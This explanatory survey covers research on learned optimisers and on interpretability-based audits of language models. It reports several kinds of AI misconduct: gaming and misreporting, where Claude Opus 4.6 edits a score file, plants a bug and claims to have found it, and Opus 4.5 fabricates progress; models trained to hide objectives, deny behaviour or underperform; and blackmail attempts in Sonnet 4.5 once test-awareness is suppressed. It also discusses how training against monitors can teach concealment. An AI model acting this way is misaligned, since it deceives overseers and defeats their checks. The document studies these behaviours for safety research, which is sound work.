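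A less exciting explanation is that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reports this result for networks with one such layer. Training would then have found the best available formula, which happens to match a gradient step. Like the calculation for the disease test, that formula would not count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The case for calling a network an optimiser is stronger when it has several layers, because each layer improves on the previous layer's rule. Networks with more layers beat plain gradient descent and matched a modified version that also transforms the inputs between steps.

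### A learned optimiser from pure prediction

In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) dropped the special training and trained transformers only to predict the next item of a sequence, as developers do with language models. Each item in these artificial sequences was a list of numbers. In the basic version, a random matrix turned each item into the next, with a little noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network could not memorise the rule and had to work it out from the items it had already seen.

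The trained networks first copied each item into the activations at the next one. After the first attention layer, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the activations at the current one, so later layers had pairs of consecutive items, which are the examples gradient descent needs. Single-layer linear networks given such pairs as input carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 numbers in each attention head with a formula that had only 16, with almost no loss in performance. They found the shorter formula hard to interpret as gradient descent, so they used probes to look for further evidence.

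Standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, gave similar results. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a hand-designed optimisation algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network. They also replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. For sequences with enough numbers per item, the network's loss hardly changed, except when they replaced the first layer, which does the copying.

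Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The next item became easier to read with probes from layer to layer, but this would be true of any network that refines its guess as it goes. Two methods that both come close to the best possible prediction will also have similar error curves, even if they work differently inside. A characteristic mistake is stronger evidence. When the researchers gave the networks separate regression examples instead of a sequence, the networks improved with more examples but did worse than they should have. The first layer was still pairing every item with the next one, so it also paired each answer with the unrelated question that followed.

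This is the clearest known case of training on prediction alone producing something that can fairly be called a learned optimiser. It is also about as harmless as an optimiser can be, because its objective is to fit the sequence so far and the network adjusts only its own rule for predicting the rest. The experiments give no evidence that the same mechanism could optimise for a different objective if given one.

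### Why this may not carry over to large language models

The sums in the example depend on linear attention, which commercial language models don't generally use. Softmax attention turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The matches 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer returns a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9. No such average can reach 6, so the layer cannot continue the pattern without some rescaling. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) raises this objection, and adds that the earlier analyses depend on linear regression tasks, on model weights of roughly a particular form and on inputs that already combine each question with its answer. It then describes a different temporary model whose predictions match those of a softmax layer. This extends the mathematics, but redescribing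 attention is not yet evidence about what a given language model has learned.

A simpler mechanism could also explain much of in-context learning. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that finds earlier items resembling the current one and predicts whatever followed them. On the numerical example it would predict something close to 4, because 2 is the nearest example to 3. Von Oswald and colleagues cite work by Olsson and others, who found that the copying part of this mechanism appeared in language models at about the time in training when the models got better at learning from their input. Gradient descent in the activations would need the same copying, so finding it in a language model doesn't show which explanation is right. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that an optimiser should do much better than nearest-example matching when each item contains many numbers. This helps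 distinguish the two explanations for their artificial sequences but is difficult to apply to words.

Von Oswald's group did not look for the gradient steps inside a pretrained language model in either paper. They expected their 2022 findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and in the 2023 paper they called for more work outside their controlled setting. Gradient descent on the input is a plausible guess about part of what large language models do.

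### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million weights and reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess by choosing each move in a single forward pass.

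Leela's developers trained this network on the results of searches that an earlier version had run, so it learned to predict which moves a search would favour. The training task was prediction from fixed data, but the data came from programs that played against themselves to win, which is a kind of reinforcement learning. The network therefore falls somewhere between a pure predictor and an agent.

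The researchers needed positions in which a simple heuristic would fail. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line, and discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong. That left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

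Leela makes this easy to test because the network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board that changed the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weak one. They then ran the network on the original board and patched in activations from the altered board, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

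They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first move. Setting one of the head's 4,096 attention values to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. A probe identified the square of the later move correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

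The results are good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line in difficult positions. A rival explanation is that it recognises familiar combinations, such as a sacrifice followed by mate, and marks the squares involved, but this would also use a move that has not happened yet. The effects were stronger in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, which suggests some specialised machinery of this sort. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search, and they make no claim about ordinary positions.

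A year later, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the same network represents several lines at once. Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. He also collected 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of a later move in one continuation often raised the probability of the other. So the network represents both lines at once, and its representation of their later moves affects the choice between them.

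Of these chess experiments, this one comes closest to finding search, but it doesn't show a general search, because the network's behaviour depended heavily on the type of position. One attention head mattered more before a checkmate and another when no mate was coming, and the size of the effects varied with the pattern of squares that the pieces moved to. Cruz couldn't determine whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. Two specialised patterns competing for the same output would produce much the same results as a network evaluating and comparing two lines of play.

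Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They read out the move that the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. They collected 8,648 such cases and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead was still present and affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could read the later move up to 79 per cent of the time. But the last layers favoured safer, quieter moves.

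To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously lost in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. However, the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain may come from bolder play, which helps in puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice.

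In these positions the network contains both limited look-ahead and a heuristic for safe play, and the heuristic overrides the look-ahead. That doesn't look much like a system that searches for whatever scores best on its objective. Leela's own search would have put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective doesn't explain the network's error.

Two studies cited by Sandmann and colleagues, one by Bush and others and one by Taufeeque and others, report planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto marked squares. These studies are evidence that networks can learn to plan, but the networks learned by acting, so the results reveal little about what prediction alone would produce. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a contrasting finding by Nikankin and others that networks can do arithmetic with a collection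 of heuristics rather than the general method one would have expected.

### Rhymes and the words that lead to them

Chess may reward look-ahead more than most tasks do. The best-known example of look-ahead in writing is the rhyming couplet, because a writer who starts the second line without a rhyme in mind may be unable to finish it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the result. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the representation of the planned word, the model changed both the ending of the line and the words before it.

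The intervention shows that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't just a by-product of reading about carrots. But a weaker explanation is still possible. An active "rabbit" feature could make all rabbit-related words more likely, including "hunger" and "starving", regardless of how the line has to end. Even if the model does aim for the last word, it is looking ahead over only one line, and the result as described doesn't show it comparing possible rhymes to find the best. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a pure predictor. Like other commercial assistants, it received further training after it learned to predict text, including some reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show which stage produced the feature.

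Hanna and Ameisen argue that researchers have been too quick to call such findings planning. Suppose a model always continues the series 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its future outputs from its activations, but the model has nothing to plan. They therefore set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that allow that word to follow (backward planning). When a model completes a sentence about the capital of Texas, it may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". That isn't backward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

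They tested the conditions on Qwen-3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which had been further trained to follow instructions. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose steadily with size among the models in between.

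Attribution graphs linked features for "accountant" to the models' choice between "a" and "an". Setting these features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed raised it sharply, while multiplying random features did not. Neither change made much difference where the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

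The "accountant" feature favours the word "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than by directly pointing towards "an". When the researchers changed the planning features and held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. They also argue against the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. In a similar task, there are five dogs and four leave, so the model has to write "is" before the number 1, and "is 1" is not a single word. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote that there "are 1 dog". A comparable test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

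The 14-billion-parameter model therefore meets both conditions when planning one word ahead. By the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, this is hardly optimisation. The sentence already determines the noun, and the model only needs to work it out before producing the article. A simple rule-based grammar program could do the same.

### Later studies of couplets and size

Couplets are harder, and the Qwen-3 models mostly failed to do what Lindsey and colleagues had reported for Claude. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines on 43 topics. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often represented what to rhyme with in advance, but even they did not shape the line to fit a chosen word. The researchers could induce some planning by pushing a model's activations towards a chosen word while the model wrote prose. This effect grew with model size, and forward planning developed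 faster than backward planning.

*What's the plan?* (January 2026) found that models of similar size can differ in how they produce rhymes. Google's Gemma2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is also active at the line break after the first line. Strengthening the feature there changes the rhyme of the second line. The feature is inactive at the break after the second line, where there is nothing left to rhyme. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the same rhymes, but it isn't especially active at the line break, and steering the rhyme from that position doesn't work. Llama may settle on its rhymes later or carry the information somewhere else.

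*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) compared more model sizes. It trained probes to predict the second rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and compared them with probes at the first word of the new line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family. In the Gemma-3 models, the difference was present at every size and rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

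The probe results can also be explained without planning. The line break comes straight after the word to be rhymed, so a probe that detects the sound of "grab it" there could predict "rabbit" from that sound alone. The stronger results in larger models might then mean only that those models store sounds more clearly. Steering in Gemma2 9B is better evidence of planning because it changes what the model writes, though it concerns a family of rhymes rather than a particular word.

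Together, the studies make it likely that larger language models represent more of the upcoming text, though how much more depends on the model family as well as size. Their findings on backward planning conflict less than they seem to, because a model can represent a rhyme in its activations and still write most of the line without using it. All the models studied are far smaller than the strongest current ones. If the trend holds, developers would find it hardest to rule out planning in the models whose knowledge they most want.

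### Plans that nobody thought to look for

Each of these experiments began with a good guess about the model's plan. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because they would have struggled to show that it was looking ahead along some other line without knowing which line that was. Hanna and Ameisen's program picked out planning features automatically, but it did so by checking whether a feature promoted the planned word or often responded to it, so it might have missed a plan to write a word they hadn't guessed, such as "bookkeeper".

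Such methods can confirm a suspected plan, but Hubinger's check requires showing that a network contains none. The inactive feature in Llama 3.1 8B rules out only one way of preparing a rhyme at one position in the text. Watching a model's behaviour doesn't rule out a plan either. Someone who saw only the moves Leela chose in those 8,648 positions would have concluded that the network had missed the win, although its middle layers had found it.

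## Audits of language models for hidden goals

The experiments on chess and rhyme found signs of planning. Finding one feature that changes the output when researchers suppress it can be enough to establish that a plan exists, but Hubinger's check requires showing that a network contains no optimisation, and no single observation can do that.

### Why absence is harder to show

Imagine a perfect tool that always recognises a search while the search is running. Researchers apply it to n forward passes on randomly chosen texts and find nothing. If the network in fact searches on a fraction p of such texts, the chance of this clean record is

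(1 − p)^n

If a network searches on a fraction p of texts of some kind, the chance that n random texts of that kind all show no search is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 100,000 clean passes, the researchers could be fairly confident that the network searches on fewer than 3 in 100,000 such texts. They would know nothing about other kinds of text, and a procedure that runs only after some rare phrase might never have run during the test. Nanda and colleagues could run their addition network on every possible input because there were only 12,769, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible inputs of twenty tokens.

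A check that covers every input would have to examine the network's mechanisms. Researchers would need to split the entire network into parts, because anything left out could contain what they were looking for. They would have to explain every part, alone and in combination, and intervene on the network to confirm that the explanations are faithful. They would also need a definition of optimisation precise enough to apply to each mechanism.

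Current tools can't yet split all of a large network into pieces. Even for the small language model that researchers took apart with VPD, the roughly 10,000 pieces form about 50 million pairs that somebody would have to check. Researchers have mostly tested the tools on the easier task of finding a property that somebody deliberately put in a model.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a network and another team tries to find it. Olah's group at OpenAI was already using the game in 2019 to measure its progress. In an example from *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a researcher alters an image classifier so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher must use only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures that the network gets wrong. The group wanted tools that would find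 such problems reliably.

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game with a language model. Samuel Marks and others trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, have a fixed set of biases. They supposedly prefer, for example, recipes that include chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

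That is a good result for finding an objective that exists. But the fourth team would have been wrong to conclude that the model had no hidden objective, and a developer who hires only one team can't know whether that team has failed in the same way. The score also doesn't separate what the teams could learn by inspecting the model from what they could learn by questioning it. In another 2025 game, which Sheshadri and colleagues attribute to Taylor and others, black-box access (sending the model text and reading its replies) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

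### Models trained to keep a secret

Several later studies compared inspection and questioning more directly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. It applied the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the vocabulary matrix as if the network had ended there. While one model wrote hints for "smile", that word became clearly more probable in the lens's output around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

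Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Some models played Taboo. Others received an instruction in Base64, a simple encoding of text, and followed it without revealing it. The rest tailored their answers to a female or male user but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and it had to guess the secret itself.

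Words read from the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings on ordinary requests, where the secret affects the answer. The same method gave almost no help on the original models, which had no secret. For direct questions about the secret, inspection still helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but prefilling helped much more. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefilling and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with those two kinds of secret. No method worked well on direct questions with Taboo.

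Inspection did worse there partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because the weights can store knowledge that is missing from every activation researchers read.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that their first draft had made inspection look unrealistically good. They had trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversation, which skewed the activations towards the secret in general. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated material. They still warn that a secret that arises over long, ordinary training may be spread more widely through a network than one planted in a single step.

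All of these methods involved running the model, so the strict meaning of "without running it" excludes them. Prefilling fits the loose meaning as long as researchers treat the reply as evidence about the model and don't rely on it as an answer.

### Automated auditors

A human team can't repeat an auditing game once it has learned the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, four for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour. They used a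 milder method for half of each group and a stronger one, which penalised confessions, for the other half.

The auditor could chat with a model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. That tool required no access to the model's internals. It used another language model to write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. This method should also suit a pure predictor, which learns to continue text.

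Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training. They raised average success on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models that had received the stronger training. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

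Inspection made a large difference in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and for criticism of governments, it succeeded in 8. But with either of two tools that relied only on the model's text, it succeeded in 15.

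The poor results were partly due to the auditor's own weaknesses. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor, or a person, might have connected these features to the cheating.

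*AuditBench* provides little evidence about false alarms, because every one of its models had a behaviour to find. False alarms could be a problem, though. When the researchers steered models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may also be too easy, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

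Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that black-box testing alone can rule out backdoors. They argue that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability, because it concerns what a model optimises for. The argument is sound, since a model can give the same answers for different reasons, but it shows only that questioning a model is insufficient. The audits give little reason to think that today's inspection tools would find what questioning misses.

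### What the Jacobian lens can read

A July 2026 study gives a better idea of which contents of a model are readable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would change the network's final activations, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

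scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, U is the vocabulary matrix, and softmax works as it does in attention. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. It agrees with the new lens in the last few layers but is much less useful in earlier ones.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the network, the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it was using "spider" to reach its answer.

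Gurnee and colleagues compare these readable contents to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once. In the middle and later layers, around 25 lens words are active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its readable contents. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model clearly still had the information that the text was Spanish, in a form that the edit did not change.

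When the researchers removed all the readable contents, the model's multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. It could still write fluently and pick facts out of a passage, and Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't depend on these contents either. So the lens seems best at showing what a model is working with at a given moment. That is useful for finding plans, but much of the knowledge that microscope AI is meant to extract may never appear in what the lens shows.

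The results suggest that a search carried out in nameable steps would often leave traces in the lens. But a network that compared the lengths of thousands of delivery routes in parallel would not need to represent them as words. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the readable contents, and they say that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass them. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

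Another limitation is that an inspector would find fewer reactions to a message in a pure predictor than in an assistant model. A model has readable contents before it is trained as an assistant, but they are different. When a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the assistant model's contents include "unsafe" and "WARNING" while it is still processing the message. At the same point, the original predictive model has only words such as "pain" and "feels".

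### Inspection before release

Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour before releasing them, and Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to episodes from these audits. In one episode, described in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports the model's testing, an automated auditor gave the model false search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up research progress to report instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

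In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another episode, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and claimed to have found it. The lens showed "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

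The transcripts alone would have revealed what the model did in both Opus 4.6 cases. The lens added evidence that the model's actions were not innocent mistakes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because researchers picked the readings by hand, and a long transcript gave them many word lists to search for a telling word.

A test with Sonnet 4.5 gives stronger evidence that inspecting a model's activations can change an audit's conclusion. The model played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that the same executive planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it stated that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. After this change, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail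 in 13 of the 180, which shows that it had avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test. In most of the altered runs it still refused, usually on ethical grounds.

The researchers also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparable model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word. The separation is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and therefore which two words to count. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice them among the other 23.

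In a further experiment, an automated auditor used the lens to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. The reference answers came from a different tool, which trains a language model to describe activations in sentences. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and the model replies in Russian. According to the sentence-writing tool, the model represented the user as Russian from the beginning of the message. The auditor with the lens reported no such representation before the word "vodka". One of the tools must be wrong, but it isn't certain which, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that the tool behind the reference answers may be unreliable. Either way, the auditor's failure to find a representation with the lens was weak evidence that none existed.

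### What a passed test is worth

A test can be useful without being perfect, and some arithmetic shows how useful. Suppose that 10 per cent of trained models contain a learned optimiser, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Contains a learned optimiser | Does not | Total |
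|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passes the test | 10 | 855 | 865 |

About 1.2 per cent of the models that pass (10 in 865) still contain an optimiser. That is a large improvement on 10 per cent, but it may not be enough if a single failure could be catastrophic.

The result depends heavily on how common optimisers are to begin with. If 90 per cent of models contained one, 90 models with an optimiser would pass along with 95 without, so nearly half of those that passed would contain an optimiser. This is a realistic worry if very accurate predictors of skilled people usually need some internal search.

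Olah hoped that developers could discard a model that failed its audit and try again. If each new model is an independent draw, retrying eventually gives them a model that passes but doesn't make the pass more trustworthy. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model with an optimiser that the test misses (0.10 × 0.10) and an 85.5 per cent chance of producing a model that has no optimiser and passes (0.90 × 0.95). The share of passing models that contain an optimiser therefore stays at 1.2 per cent, however many attempts developers make. In practice, a long run of failures should reduce their confidence in the model that finally passes, because it suggests that their training method produces optimisers more often than they had assumed.

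A second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first one's, would catch nine of the ten remaining optimisers and reduce the share to about 0.12 per cent. But if both tests read only the contents that the Jacobian lens can reach, an optimiser that works outside those contents could pass both.

### Training against the test

After a failure, developers will probably change something about the training instead of repeating it. Suppose the proportion of models that pass then rises from 86.5 to 95 per cent. The developers couldn't tell from the pass rate whether the change eliminated the optimisers or only made them harder to detect. If it eliminated them, the only remaining failures would be the 5 per cent of false alarms. If optimisers were as common as before but the test flagged them no more often than other models, the pass rate would also be 95 per cent,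 but 10 per cent of the approved models would contain an optimiser, more than eight times the earlier share.

Concealment becomes more likely if the test result is part of the training objective. Gradient descent would then adjust the weights to improve the result, either by removing the optimiser or by making it harder for the tool to detect. This can happen without the network intending to deceive anyone. Olah saw benefits in giving a network feedback on how it reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. But he and his coauthors warned that, without care, "this may lead to the model fooling us".

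*AuditBench* provides some indirect evidence for this concern. Its stronger training only taught models not to admit their behaviour in words, yet the tools that work on activations also went from helping the auditor to hindering it. No model in the study was trained against those tools, so the results don't show how much worse the effect would be with such training.

Training can change a model's readings and its behaviour together. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what to say if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, so the new readings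 reflected something that the model was using. Without this experiment, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had become more honest or its internal contents only looked more honest.

Developers could reduce the danger by keeping one test out of all training decisions and using it only on the finished model. This works properly only once, because if the model fails and they change the training in response, they have begun to train against that test too.

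## Tests in which the knowledge to be recovered was already known

In the second step of microscope AI, researchers look for knowledge the model picked up from its data, whereas inspectors in an audit look for something a person put into the model. If what the model learned is new, nobody can check the answer, so researchers have practised on data whose rules they already know, such as the orbits of planets and the moves of a board game.

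Knowing the answer helps researchers distinguish three ways the second step can fail. The model may never have learned the rule, because it predicts well by some other method. It may have learned the rule in a form that the tool can't read. Or the tool may report a pattern that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the model's predictions. If researchers didn't know the rule, they would find nothing in the first two cases and couldn't tell them apart, and in the third they might mistake the unused pattern for a discovery.

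### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

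They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. The model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

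Vafa and colleagues tested what the model had learned without looking inside it. They trained it a little further on new tasks and studied how it generalised, because someone who knows Newton's laws can work out a lot from a few examples. In one test, they made 100 small data sets in which the correct answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine how an orbit continues. They trained a separate copy of the model on each data set and compared the copies with a reference model that received those quantities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

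In another test, they gave the model the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from the reference model's predictions, so the formula search did not cause the failure.

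An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a sun. This didn't make the solar-system test unfair, because the researchers had rescaled the forces separately for each planet, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the regression returned F ∝ m₁ / e^r, which is also wrong.

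A harder objection to dismiss is that further training examines a model's contents only indirectly. The weights might contain a usable representation of force that the new training failed to use. Vafa and colleagues chose this method because people mostly use such models by adapting them to new tasks, and they note that a standard probe can't show which of several readable representations a model relies on. But microscope AI depends on what is in the model, whether or not further training would use it. The results are strong evidence that Newton's law isn't the model's natural basis for learning new things, but weaker evidence that the model contains no trace of it.

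### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did look inside the model, which Vafa's team had released. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own list of numbers in the weights. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The researchers looked for a direction along which the bins line up in the right order and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a fit no better than guessing the average. The best direction had an R² of 0.86.

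That is worse than it sounds. The bins run from −50 to 50 astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun. For evenly spaced bins, an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. (Because the lists are part of the weights, this is one of the few measurements that require no forward pass.)

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute gravity. But this network forecasts positions very accurately, so it must distinguish neighbouring bins somehow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the map may be stored in a form that a single direction can't capture. If so, the low score is due partly to the tool and not only to the model.

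They then trained new networks on a simpler problem, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and replaced the bins with ordinary decimal coordinates. Adding a little noise to the inputs during training kept small errors from building up. The most interesting change was to the number of past positions that the network could see. Two are enough in principle, because for small time steps Newton's law gives, approximately,

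next position = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier and is now at (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without gravity, the planet would have moved to (1.020, 0.199).

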